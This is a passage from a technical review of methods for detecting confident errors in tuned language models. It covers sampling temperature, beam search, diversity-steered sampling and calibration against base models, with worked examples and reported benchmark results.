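Suppose a base model answers Toronto 40% of the time, always in the same words, and Ottawa 60% of the time, in four wordings with 15% each. Tuning then squares the probability of each whole answer, giving Toronto 0.16 and each Ottawa wording 0.0225. After rescaling, Toronto has 0.64 and Ottawa 0.36. A temperature of 2 over whole answers would restore the original 40% and 60%. But real samplers apply temperature to one token at a time. If the first token settles the city, its probabilities are also 0.64 and 0.36, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.57 and 0.43. Toronto stays ahead, even though tuning only sharpened the distribution, because the sampler rescales next-token probabilities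 regardless of how many different answers could follow each token.

Another difficulty is that raising the temperature makes the long tail of unsuitable tokens more likely to be sampled. Suppose 10,000 of these tokens each have a probability of one in a million, or 1% in total. Their combined share rises to 9% at a temperature of 1.2 and to 50% at 1.5. At 9% per token, a 20-token answer has about an 85% chance of containing at least one unsuitable token. The resulting disagreement between samples is unrelated to whether the model has learned the answer.

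Nucleus sampling removes this tail, but it can also remove the disagreement that a detector needs. If the program applies a cutoff of 0.9 before the temperature, Toronto meets it alone with a probability of 0.93, so the program removes Ottawa at every temperature setting.

### Right answers scatter too

For one-token answers without such a tail, a higher temperature makes samples of a wrong answer agree less often. In the earlier example, tuning gave Toronto a probability of 0.93. At a temperature of 2, this falls to 0.68, and the chance that ten samples agree falls from 49% to 2%. But the same setting also applies to questions the model gets right. Suppose that on another question the right answer has a probability of 0.99, and three wrong answers share the rest equally.

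| Temperature | Wrong answer | Right answer | Gap | Ten samples agree, wrong | Ten samples agree, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 49% | 90% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 2% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.04 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A detector that checks only for unanimity gets worse at a temperature of 2, because the ten samples rarely all agree even when the model's answer is right. Its AUROC for these two questions falls from 0.71 to 0.59. A detector that counts how many of the ten samples match the model's most probable answer improves, from 0.72 to 0.81. At a temperature of 2, the gap between the two probabilities is wide enough to affect the counts. At much higher temperatures, all four answers become about equally likely and the gap closes again.

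The improvement depends on the wrong answer starting with the lower probability. If the wrong answer had 0.99 and the right one 0.93, with the same competing answers, the counting detector's AUROC would fall from 0.28 to 0.19. If tuning had given both answers the same probability, with the same competing answers, the AUROC would stay at 0.5.

The effect of temperature also depends on the number of rival answers. An answer with a probability of 0.93 and a single rival falls only to 0.78 at a temperature of 2, not to 0.68. Samples would therefore vary less when the answer is a popular misconception whose only serious rival is the truth than when it is a guess at an obscure name. The errors that are hardest to detect may thus also respond least to a higher temperature.

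### Temperature tests on chat models

Liu varied the temperature on 50 TruthfulQA questions, drawing five samples per question. The single-cluster rate fell from 62% at a temperature of 0.3 to 46% at 0.7, 42% at 1.0 and 38% at 1.5. The average number of clusters rose from 1.56 to 2.42 over the same range. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 reduced the number of single-cluster questions by two.

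This small fall fits the earlier sign, from varying the number of samples, that most of these answers had probabilities very close to 1. If an answer has a single rival, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 would cut the chance of five matching samples from 59% to 35% when the answer's probability at 1.0 is 0.9, from 95% to 80% when it is 0.99, and from 99.5% to 95% when it is 0.999. The observed rate fell by about a tenth, which is between the last two cases. Liu's grouping by letter overlap makes this comparison rough.

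Nucleus sampling didn't increase diversity. On 200 questions with ten samples each, Qwen3-14B's single-cluster rate rose from 28.5% to 30.0% with a cutoff of 0.95 and to 33.5% with a cutoff of 0.9. Liu concludes that other ways of decoding can't undo the effect of tuning. But the experiment compared ordinary sampling at temperature 1 only with the two cutoffs and a temperature of 0.7, all of which narrow the distribution, so it was unlikely to find an improvement. Liu also doesn't report AUROC by temperature, so the results show how often the samples agreed but not whether a detector performed better.

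Huang and colleagues did measure detection. They drew ten new samples for each confident error at several temperatures, and recorded how often the error recurred and how well agreement separated errors from correct answers:

| Temperature | Mistral-7B, errors recurring | Mistral-7B, AUROC | Qwen3-8B, errors recurring | Qwen3-8B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 0.512 | 96.1% | 0.506 |
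| 0.5 | 82.6% | 0.528 | 86.8% | 0.511 |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 0.535 | 72.3% | 0.516 |
| 1.0 | 44.1% | 0.548 | 49.5% | 0.525 |

The share of recurring errors fell by about half, but the AUROC rose by less than 0.04, so confident right answers must have become less consistent by almost as much. If Mistral's AUROC depends only on whether the samples were unanimous, it equals (1 + c − w)/2, where c is the share of right answers that recurred and w is the share of errors that recurred. This implies that about 75% of the right answers recurred at a temperature of 0.7 and 54% at 1.0. A detector that accepted only unanimous answers at 1.0 would then reject 56% of the errors and 46% of the right answers.

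As in their other test of agreement, the AUROCs are low partly because the answers chosen all had a confidence of at least 0.95. Changing the temperature could matter more on ordinary questions. The table also stops at a temperature of 1.0, well below the one at which the gap was widest in the worked example.

Huang and colleagues describe the extra variety at 1.0 as incoherence that doesn't restore accuracy, but their own figures are slightly more favorable. The right answer appeared in 12.4% of Mistral's new samples at 1.0, compared with 7.1% at 0.7, and Qwen's share rose from 5.9% to 10.8%. However, a detector relies on errors scattering more than right answers do, and here the difference was very small.

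The same team tried sampling as a defence against confident errors. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, drawing ten reasoning paths at a temperature of 0.7 reduced these errors from 324 to 302 while keeping 97.4% of the confident right answers. In a broader test on four chat models, the system drew five samples and declined to answer if the most common answer had less than 60% of the votes. This eliminated 1.5% to 6.3% of the confident errors. However, a control run with greedy decoding and no defence eliminated 0.5% to 3.7%, so sampling added only about one to four percentage points.

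That voting rule was lenient, since an answer needed only three votes out of five to pass. It kept at least 98.6% of the right answers in every model, although the researchers required only 97%. A stricter rule would have caught more errors, but the AUROCs in the table suggest it would have rejected nearly as many right answers.

Useful disagreement doesn't always require a high temperature. Agreement worked well for Zollo and colleagues at a temperature of only 0.7, but they drew 100 samples per question. Drawing that many samples takes a lot of compute, so other researchers have looked for better ways to choose ten answers.

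### Candidates from beam search

Ten samples from a concentrated distribution are mostly copies of one another. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) replaced them with candidates from beam search, which looks for the most probable answers instead of drawing answers at random. With a width of ten, beam search extends each partial answer with possible next tokens at every step and keeps the ten most probable results. It ends with ten different strings and their probabilities.

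The detector then compares each candidate with the answer it is checking, usually the greedy one:

U = Σ w_i · (1 − s(b_i, y)), with w_i = p(b_i) / Σ p(b_j)

Here b_i is a candidate, y is the answer under test, and s is their similarity in meaning, from 0 to 1, as measured by an inference classifier. The weights w_i make improbable candidates count less than probable ones. In the ordinary version of this score, called dissimilarity, each sample counts equally.

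In one illustration, a model is asked to name the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. All five random samples give the wrong answer, Canberra, so the measured confidence is 1. Beam search finds Canberra with probability 0.90, Melbourne with 0.07 and three other cities with 0.01 each, which lowers the measured confidence to 0.90. The lower value helps detect the error if correct answers to other questions have probabilities nearer to 0.99.

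Fadeeva and colleagues also worked out when beam search gives the more accurate estimate of dissimilarity. Random sampling is right on average, but its squared error is σ²/M for M samples, where σ² is the variance of the dissimilarity between a sampled answer and y. Beam search has no random error, but it ignores every answer outside the beam. If the beam covers a total probability m, and average dissimilarity differs by δ inside and outside it, the error is (1 − m)δ. Beam search is therefore more accurate when

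(1 − m)δ < σ/√M

Since δ can't exceed 1 and σ can't exceed 0.5 for a score between 0 and 1, they also give a sufficient condition that requires neither, m > 1 − 1/(2√M). With ten candidates, the beam has to cover about 84% of the probability. It did so for 22.7% of 2,000 TriviaQA questions with the base version of Gemma 3 4B, and for about 41% of those with two-token answers. Chat models should meet the condition more often because their probability is more concentrated. In the one-token example with four possible cities, a beam of ten covers all four and gives the exact values of 0.93 and 0.99, whereas ten samples have standard errors of about 0.08 and 0.03.

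A better estimate of disagreement is useful only if disagreement predicts errors. The main results use the prediction–rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as a system rejects the riskiest ones. Rejecting at random scores 0, and rejecting in the ideal order scores 1. The table gives the PRR of dissimilarity averaged over six question-answering data sets, with ten samples or ten beam candidates:

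| Model | Base, samples | Base, beam | Chat, samples | Chat, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.505 | 0.543 | 0.379 | 0.417 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.630 | 0.650 | 0.206 | 0.252 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.477 | 0.478 | 0.327 | 0.355 |

Beam search helped in all six cases, and the average gain was larger on chat models (0.037) than on base models (0.020). But it closed only 11% to 30% of the gap between the base and chat versions. The gains are about as large as the reported uncertainties, which range from 0.02 to 0.07, although they are less likely to be due to chance because they appeared in every case.

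Some of the difference between base and chat models does not come from repeated sampling, since the probability of the single greedy answer also became less reliable. Its PRR fell from 0.471 on Gemma's base version to 0.292 on the chat version. On the chat version, average token entropy scored 0.317, higher than dissimilarity did even with beam search. The best result, 0.345, came from multiplying beam-search dissimilarity by the answer's negative log-probability. Adding this log-probability term improved the PRR by twice as much as switching from sampling to beam search.

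Semantic entropy also seemed to benefit from beam candidates, with its average PRR on Gemma's base version rising from 0.401 to 0.472. However, Fadeeva and colleagues used the usual entropy formula for beam candidates but an unweighted average of −log p over the meaning groups for sampling. For ten samples, that average is 1.20 when they split nine to one and 0.69 when they split evenly, even though an even split shows more disagreement. Some of the gain may therefore come from correcting the formula.

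### Beams against temperature

The same paper compares detection across temperatures, although only for base models. Fadeeva and colleagues used 500 questions from each of TriviaQA and CoQA and tried six temperatures from 0.7 to 1.7. The table shows the PRR of dissimilarity for some of them:

| Candidates | Gemma, TriviaQA | Gemma, CoQA | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.703 | 0.455 | 0.561 | 0.451 |
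| Temperature 1.0 | 0.742 | 0.465 | 0.599 | 0.431 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0.718 | 0.406 | 0.555 | 0.397 |
| Temperature 1.7 | 0.680 | 0.372 | 0.569 | 0.304 |
| Beam search | 0.771 | 0.561 | 0.623 | 0.502 |

The best temperature was never above 1.2, and beam search outperformed all six temperatures in every column. A chat model might benefit from a higher temperature because its distribution is narrower to begin with.

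The researchers weighted each sample by p^(1−1/T) to correct for the change in temperature, so this isn't quite a test of simply raising it. At a temperature of 2, a Toronto sample with an original probability of 0.93 gets a weight of 0.96, and an Ottawa sample with 0.035 gets 0.19. The weights are meant to recover the disagreement at temperature 1, so the higher temperature serves only to find rare answers. The weights are exact only for one-token answers, because for longer answers they omit the rescaling at each token, which differs from answer to answer.

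Beam search has a similar problem with length. On Gemma's base version, its advantage over sampling shrank as answers grew and became negligible at about seven tokens, because random samples of long answers contain fewer exact duplicates for beam search to avoid. The ten most probable strings may also be ten ways of writing the same thing. If every sentence in a chat model's beam names Toronto, the detector finds no disagreement, however much probability the model gives to sentences outside the beam that name Ottawa.

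Diverse beam search splits the candidates into groups and penalizes a group for choosing the same tokens as the others. It did worse than plain beam search in most of the tests, possibly because answers with different tokens can still mean the same thing.

### Steering away from meanings already given

Park and Cho's method penalizes repeated meanings instead of repeated words. Park and Cho, in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, draw the first answer in the usual way. For each later answer, the program considers the possible next tokens one by one. It adds a token to the unfinished answer, and an inference classifier estimates how far the result and each earlier answer imply each other. The program then lowers the token's log-probability in proportion to the highest similarity found:

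log q(token) = log p(token) − λ · max E + constant

E is the similarity to an earlier answer, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Inference classifiers normally compare complete sentences, so Park and Cho fine-tuned theirs on truncated sentences, updating only about 0.3% of the classifier's parameters.

Suppose the first sample names Toronto, which has a probability of 0.93. If λ = 3 and the similarity is 1 for another Toronto answer and 0 for any other city, the probability that the second sample names Toronto falls to 0.40. Ordinary sampling would need about 14 samples on average to produce a different city.

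These numbers also restore the base model's distribution, but only because the penalty happens to cancel the reward advantage in the example. The method penalizes the first answer whether it is right or wrong, so a right answer with a probability of 0.99 would fall to 0.83 in the second sample.

Park and Cho therefore weight each answer by p/q, its original probability divided by its probability under the penalty. If the second sample names Ottawa, its weight is 0.035/0.30, or about 0.12, while the first sample has a weight of 1. The estimated shares are then 0.90 for Toronto and 0.10 for Ottawa, instead of one half each. This correction is necessary, but it limits how much the method can help with a tuned model. Steering finds rare answers sooner, and the weights then shrink them back to their probabilities in the tuned distribution. Weighted beam search has the same limit. Both methods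 can distinguish a probability of 0.93 from one of 0.99, but can't recover the base model's uncertainty about an answer that tuning has made nearly certain.

On four question-answering data sets, Park and Cho found that their sampler matched or beat the baselines while covering more meaning groups with the same number of samples. The extra comparisons add computation. With ten possible tokens at each of 20 positions, the tenth answer alone requires 3,600 classifications, because every option is compared with nine earlier answers in both directions. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, but not its gradients.

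More variety isn't always a sign of error, since a request such as "Name one way to measure the Hubble constant" has several right answers. To allow for such questions, Park and Cho also tested a measure based on pairs of successive answers, called mutual information. If the model has learned the subject, its second answer shouldn't depend on its first, so dependence between them is taken as a sign that it hasn't. If half of the pairs name Toronto twice and the other half Ottawa twice, the mutual information is log 2, or 0.69. It is 0 if the two answers are independent, but also if every answer names Toronto, so this measure misses self-consistent errors too.

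### Asking for several answers in one reply

Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed along with their account of typicality bias, changes the prompt instead of the sampler. The user asks for several answers in one reply, with a probability for each. Even a model that always gives its most typical reply should then name more than one answer, because a typical reply to such a request is a list. The method needs only the text of the reply, so it works on commercial models that don't provide token probabilities.

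According to Liu, DPO cut diversity from 20.8% to 10.8% in one study, and verbalized sampling recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity without retraining. These figures are evidence of greater variety, but they don't show whether the listed answers help tell errors from correct answers.

Using the list to detect errors would require a different score. A model asked for several possible capitals of Canada will list several cities whether or not it knows the capital, so the number of different answers doesn't show whether it knows. The score would have to use the stated probabilities instead. A reply that gives Toronto 0.6, Ottawa 0.3 and Montreal 0.1 has an entropy of 0.90, while one that gives Ottawa 0.97 and two others 0.015 each has an entropy of 0.16. These probabilities are the model's stated confidence, and in tests by Zollo and colleagues, stated confidence was a much weaker signal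 than agreement. Asking for alternatives may produce better estimates than asking about one answer, but this would have to be tested on questions with known answers.

Rewording the question also changes the prompt, and there is direct evidence that it helps detection. In the comparison by Cox and colleagues, it closed about half of the gap between Llama 2 and its chat version.

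## Checking the chat model's answer against its base model

New sampling methods can't recover uncertainty that tuning has removed from the chat model's distribution. The base model may still have it, because pretraining tends to match confidence to accuracy. A detector could therefore take the answer from the chat model and use the base model to estimate its risk. It could draw samples from the base model and count how many match the chat model's answer, or compute the base model's probability of that answer directly.

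### Counting matches among base-model samples

*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) describes a single-model version of the counting method. The program takes the model's greedy answer, draws ten more from the same model, and uses the share that agree with the greedy answer as the confidence. After preference tuning, all ten may match the greedy answer even when it is wrong. Drawing the ten from the base model could avoid this.

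Suppose a chat model names Toronto as the capital of Canada and Tokyo as the capital of Japan, each in all ten of its samples. A self-consistency detector gives both answers the same risk score. The base model's ten samples for Canada are four Toronto, three Ottawa, two Montreal and one Vancouver, and for Japan they are nine Tokyo and one Kyoto. The base model's support is 0.4 for Toronto and 0.9 for Tokyo, so a threshold of 0.5 flags only Toronto, the wrong answer. If these shares are the base model's true probabilities, ten new samples per question would give Tokyo more support than Toronto about 99% of the time.

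The detector can also flag correct answers. If the chat model had correctly answered Ottawa, the base model's support in the same samples would have been 0.3, and the detector would have flagged the answer.

A literature search found no direct test of this method, so the case for it depends on measurements of base models. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a base model's confidence in its most common answer usually matches its accuracy. If the chat model gives that same answer, the base model's support should be a reasonable estimate of the chance that it is right. If the chat model gives a different answer, the finding doesn't apply directly, and the base model's support will often underestimate that chance. Tuning can improve accuracy, so the chat model's choice is itself evidence that its answer is right.

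For example, suppose that on each of 100 questions the base model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.6, and that this answer is right on 60 of them. The chat model gives the same answer on 70 questions and is right on 51. On the other 30, it gives an answer with a base probability of 0.2 and is right on 15, while the base model's favourite is right on 9. Support is then 0.6 for the group of answers with 73% accuracy and 0.2 for the group with 50% accuracy, so it underestimates accuracy in both groups but ranks them correctly. If the chat model's own samples were unanimous on all 100 questions, their agreement would have an AUROC of 0.5, and using the base model's support would raise it to 0.61.

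Huang and colleagues' counts of confident answers allow a rough estimate for real models. The base version of Qwen3-8B gave 3% as many confident wrong answers as the chat version and 37% as many confident right ones. If every confident base-model answer matched a confident chat-model answer, checking whether the base model was also confident would separate the chat model's confident right answers from its confident wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.67. Agreement among the chat model's own samples was close to chance on a similar selection. The 0.67 is optimistic because it assumes complete overlap between the two models' confident answers, and Huang and colleagues didn't report the actual overlap.

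The method can't catch an error that pretraining produced. If the base model also names Toronto in nine of ten samples, its answers will support the wrong one. The method also requires ten more answers from a second model. Liu discusses an approach that takes less computation, in which developers train a network to predict how much a model's answers will vary. A network that learns from a chat model will treat repeated errors as certain, so Liu suggests using a base model as the teacher.

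### Letting the base model score the answer

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, have the base model score the chat model's answer instead of writing its own. The program gives the base model the question followed by the finished answer, and a single run yields the probability of each token. The confidence is the average of these probabilities:

c = (1/T) Σ_t p_base(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the question, y_t is token t of the chat model's answer, y_<t is the part of the answer before it, and T is the number of tokens. If the answer is the single token "Toronto", the confidence is 0.40. The sampling method estimates this same value with a standard error of about 0.15.

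Longer answers are harder to score this way. If a name has three tokens with probabilities of 0.40, 0.99 and 0.99, the base model gives the whole name a probability of 0.39, but the average token probability is 0.79. The two easy tokens raise the average and largely obscure the first token's low probability. The score also applies to only one wording. A base model that would write "Ottawa" may give a low probability to "The capital city is Ottawa", even though the meaning is the same.

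Tan and colleagues limited both problems by asking for brief answers and showing the models five worked examples. They tested chat models from three families (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Olmo 2 7B) on TriviaQA, Natural Questions, WebQuestions, SQuAD and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for Llama on two of these data sets. The projection is a version of the method that needs less computation.

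| Data set | Chat model's token probability | Stated confidence | Semantic entropy | Base-model score | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.177 | 0.244 | 0.031 | 0.039 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.269 | 0.493 | 0.246 | 0.249 |

Across all 15 combinations of model and data set, the average ECE was 0.164 for the base-model score and 0.186 for the projection. These are 42.9% and 35.3% lower than the 0.287 for stated confidence, the best baseline that needs no labelled answers and works on every data set. The base-model score was almost perfectly calibrated for Llama on TriviaQA, but its error of 0.246 on Natural Questions is still large.

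The comparison puts semantic entropy at a disadvantage because it isn't a probability of being right. Tan and colleagues rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1. If they divided by the maximum for ten samples, a five-to-five split would get a confidence of 0.70, although each answer has only half the samples. They also drew the samples at a temperature of 0.5, which makes unanimous answers more common. The high ECE therefore doesn't show that semantic entropy ranked the answers badly.

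### A projection in place of the second model

Running the base model on every answer takes extra time and memory. To avoid this, Tan and colleagues trained a small add-on that estimates the base model's score from the chat model's final hidden state, which is what a language model's output layer converts into next-token probabilities. The add-on is a linear map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) from the chat model's final hidden state to the base model's.

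The researchers ran both models on the same questions and chat-model answers, using up to 10,000 questions per data set. They trained the mapping to minimize the squared difference between the mapped state and the base model's actual state, which doesn't require answers marked right or wrong. After training, the system passes the mapped state through the base model's output layer and averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The chat model still writes its answers from its original states, so the answers don't change.

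When Tan and colleagues trained the projection on one data set and tested it on another, its ECE stayed about the same on average. Temperature scaling, which uses marked answers to choose the temperature that makes confidence match accuracy, had an ECE 0.089 higher on a new data set than on the one used to fit it. The projection also worked at each stage of Olmo 2's training. On TriviaQA, the model's own token probabilities had an ECE of 0.163 after SFT, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after RLVR, while the projection's ECE was between 0.027 and 0.058.

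Tan and colleagues conclude from the success of such a simple map that tuning doesn't entirely erase the information needed for calibration. That is plausible, but a low ECE could also come from lowering confidence to about the right level on average. Recovering the base model's doubts about particular answers would also improve how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. AUROC measures this, but they don't report it.

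Their test of selective answering doesn't settle this. At every confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.95, the answers the projection accepted were more accurate than those the chat model's own confidence accepted. But if a method simply lowers all confidence scores, fewer answers pass each threshold, and those that do are likely to be more accurate. A fair test would compare accuracy when both methods accept the same number of answers.

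The Brier score gives some indirect evidence about ranking. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Both poor calibration and poor ranking raise it, so if two methods have a similar ECE, a lower Brier score suggests better ranking. For Llama on TriviaQA, the Brier scores were almost the same with temperature scaling (0.170) and with the base model's confidence (0.172), which suggests that using the base model improved ranking little or not at all. On MMLU, the scores were 0.202 and 0.147 at a similar ECE, so the base model probably improved ranking there.

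### Fitting a temperature where the two models agree

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use the base model only to choose a temperature for the chat model. Their method, disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), is mainly for multiple-choice questions. It compares the two models' probabilities for the options and looks for the temperature τ that minimizes the average of

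KL(p_base ‖ p_chat,τ)

over the questions where both models choose the same option. Once it has found τ, the system no longer needs the base model.

In the Canadian example, Toronto is the most likely answer for both models, with a probability of 0.40 in the base model and 0.93 in the chat model. The best-fitting temperature for this question alone is about 4.8, which lowers the chat model's probability to 0.42. DACA fits one temperature to a whole set of questions.

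Including the questions on which the models disagree would make the chat model underconfident. The base model's confidence applies to its own answer, which may be right less often than the chat model's. In the example with 100 questions, the chat model was right on 66, so giving it the base model's confidence of 0.6 on every question would make it underconfident by six percentage points. Matching the whole distributions does more harm, because on the 30 questions where the models disagree, it pulls the probability of the chat model's chosen answer towards 0.2, although that answer is right half the time.

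When the temperature is fitted to a single disputed question, there can be no finite best value. Suppose the chat model gives Toronto 0.93 and splits the rest equally among three other cities, while the base model gives Toronto only 0.20. Raising the temperature lowers the chat model's probability for Toronto toward 0.25, where all four cities are equally likely, but it can't reach 0.20. The fit therefore keeps improving as the temperature rises.

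Luo and colleagues overgeneralize when they state that this happens whenever the base model gives the chat model's choice less than an equal share of the probability. If the chat model gives Toronto 0.50, Ottawa 0.48 and two other cities 0.01 each, and the base model gives them 0.20, 0.78, 0.01 and 0.01, the best temperature is only about 1.04. A much higher temperature would move probability to the two cities that both models give only 0.01. The general point still holds, since disputed questions often push the temperature up.

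DACA reduced calibration error about as much as methods that need labeled answers. On MMLU, with a separate temperature for each subject, it lowered the average ECE of Gemma 3 12B's chat version from 23.7% to 8.6%, compared with 9.7% for temperature scaling. In *BaseCal*, however, the base-model score had a lower ECE on MMLU than DACA for all three models tested.

A chat model's answer can also be checked against an unrelated base model. OpenAI hasn't released a base version of GPT-4o, so Luo and colleagues used three unrelated base models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. On MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions, GPT-4o's expected calibration error fell from 21.2% to between 7.0% and 8.0%. The best-calibrated base model gave the lowest error.

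For open-ended questions, Luo and colleagues ask each model whether the chat model's answer is correct and fit the temperature to the probabilities of Yes and No. On TruthfulQA, this lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5 32B's chat version from 31.0% to 5.2%. Fitting the temperature can't improve error detection here. With only two options, it never changes which of two answers has the higher probability of Yes, so the AUROC of that probability stays the same. With four options, the order of questions by confidence can change a little, but a single temperature can't identify the answers that the base model doubts.

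### Using the disputed questions

Ignoring every disputed question discards a lot of data. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that the median chat model disagreed with its base model on 29% of MedMCQA questions and 47% of questions in MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. When the researchers gradually added disputed questions back to the fit at full weight, ECE fell until roughly half had been returned, then rose again. The initial fall suggests DACA had left the chat models somewhat overconfident. One likely reason is that questions on which the models agree tend to be easier, so a temperature fitted to them alone is too low for the rest.

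SupportCal gives each disputed question a weight between 0 and 1. It first divides the base model's probability for the chat model's answer by the base model's probability for its own most likely answer. If these are 0.3 and 0.5, the ratio is 0.6. SupportCal then computes the same ratio for several other base models of similar size, averages those ratios, and multiplies the first ratio by the average to get the weight. If two other models have ratios of 0.8 and 0.4, their average is also 0.6, so the weight is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Questions that are not disputed keep a weight of 1.

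On MedMCQA, the average expected calibration error (ECE) over 12 chat models was 31.9% without calibration, 6.7% with DACA and 5.1% with SupportCal. On MathQA, with seven models, it was 26.4%, 7.8% and 5.7%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from using a base model at all. On MathQA, reordering the answer options and averaging the chat model's predictions achieved a similar improvement without a base model, with an ECE of 7.5%. SupportCal chooses the group of other base models that most supports the chat model's disputed answers, so it may select models that make the same mistakes. It applies only to tasks with a fixed list of answers.

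Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, compare the chat model with its base model layer by layer. Their method, Dual-Align, converts the hidden state at each layer into probabilities for the answer options. When the two models agree on an answer, they stay similar through most layers, but the chat model ends up more confident, which the paper calls confidence drift. When they disagree, they diverge sharply at an intermediate layer, which the paper calls process drift.

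Dual-Align corrects confidence drift by matching the final probabilities, as DACA does. For process drift, it converts the chosen option's scores at every layer from the point of divergence onwards into shares that add up to one. It then chooses the temperature so that the entropy of the shares is similar in both models. The size of the divergence determines how much each goal counts for a given question.

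On MMLU, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 10.8% without calibration, 7.8% with DACA and 2.9% with Dual-Align. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 23.8%, 16.8% and 5.2%. The paper's explanation for these results is less convincing. It interprets low entropy as a sign that the model settles on an answer early and stays uniformly confident, but equal scores at every layer would give the highest possible entropy. Dual-Align also ends with a single temperature, so like DACA it can do little to improve the ranking of answers.

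### Reasoning models and the contrary result

In an appendix to their study of agreement in reasoning models, Zollo and colleagues found that base-model scores can rank answers worse than chance. They tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each with its own base model. They scored each answer by averaging the base model's token probabilities, once over the whole response and once without the reasoning. The table compares the AUROCs of these two scores with that of agreement among 100 samples from the reasoning model.

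| Data set | Base-model score, whole response | Base-model score, answer only | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.385 | 0.490 | 0.795 |
| PolyMath | 0.353 | 0.544 | 0.903 |
| SciQ | 0.418 | 0.397 | 0.817 |
| TriviaQA | 0.357 | 0.504 | 0.894 |
| WebQuestions | 0.429 | 0.480 | 0.718 |

Agreement was also better calibrated, except on WebQuestions, where its calibration error was 0.204 and the whole-response score's was 0.136. But the whole-response score had an AUROC of only 0.429 there, so a developer who compared calibration alone would have chosen a score that ranks wrong answers above right ones more often than not.

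Zollo and colleagues suggest that long reasoning differs too much from the text a base model is likely to produce, and that tuned models can solve problems their base models can't. The calibration results on GSM8K fit this explanation. The five models got 91% of the problems right on average, so even a confidence of 100% on every answer would be too high by only about nine points on average. The whole-response score had a calibration error of 0.40, so it was mostly far too low.

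Leaving out the reasoning raised the average AUROC from 0.39 to 0.48, which is still no better than guessing, and made calibration much worse. On GSM8K, the calibration error doubled to 0.81, which implies that the base model gave mostly correct answers a probability of only about 0.1, probably because it scored the final number without the steps that led to it. Removing the reasoning avoids text to which the base model may assign a low probability, but it also removes the evidence for the answer.

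Improbable text also doesn't explain why wrong responses tended to get higher whole-response scores than right ones. This happened on all five data sets and, averaged over them, in all five models, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Length may be part of the reason. Liu found that Qwen3-14B's wrong responses to GSM8K problems tended to be longer, so that length predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.849. If the extra text repeats earlier phrases, a base model will predict it easily, which raises the average. Zollo and colleagues didn't test this, but comparing responses of equal length would.

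The prompt may matter too. Tan and colleagues gave the base model five examples of short answers, while Zollo and colleagues gave no examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed final answer. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) separates uncertainty about the answer from uncertainty about its format. If a base model has a 50% chance of using the requested format, and a 60% chance of answering Ottawa when it does, the probability of getting Ottawa in that format is only 0.30. If this discount were the same for every question, it would lower confidence without changing the ranking, but a discount that varies between questions would add noise.

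Sampling from the base model might still work despite these results. If the base model writes its own reasoning and the detector compares only final answers, the base model never has to score the chat model's text. When base models reason before answering, their majority answer on GSM8K is usually right, so their samples might be a useful check on arithmetic even where base-model scores fail. They would help less on harder problems that only the tuned model can solve, because few of the base model's samples would reach the correct answer.

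### When the base model isn't available

Companies that sell access to closed models usually keep the base weights private, so outsiders can't sample from the base model or score answers with it. Even when the base weights are public, the projection in *BaseCal* needs the chat model's hidden states, so the user has to run the chat model too. DACA's experiment with GPT-4o suggests that users could substitute another developer's model.

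Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a similar idea with pairs of instruction-tuned models. Their detector runs a second model once over the first model's answer and measures how improbable the answer's tokens are under the second model. In one example, Llama 3 8B gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and Qwen2.5 7B assigns "1942" a low probability. On MMLU, ranking answers by this score separated correct from incorrect ones with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy.

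The choice of the second model made a large difference on TriviaQA questions without a supporting passage. Llama 3 8B scored the answers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with an AUROC of 0.938, compared with 0.851 for the smaller model's own token probabilities. Llama 3 8B scored Qwen2.5 7B's answers with an AUROC of 0.748, lower than the 0.823 for Qwen's own token entropy.

The chat model inherits errors from its base model's pretraining. A second model from another family is less likely to share them, as the study of self-consistent errors found, which gives it an advantage over the base model. Gorbett and Jana also report that having the second model write its own answer and checking whether the two match ranks answers better than scoring the tokens, but takes 10 to 100 times as much computation. Their comparison used tuned models, but it is a reason to test sampling from the base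 model despite the extra computation.

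## Training methods that keep wrong answers from becoming unanimous

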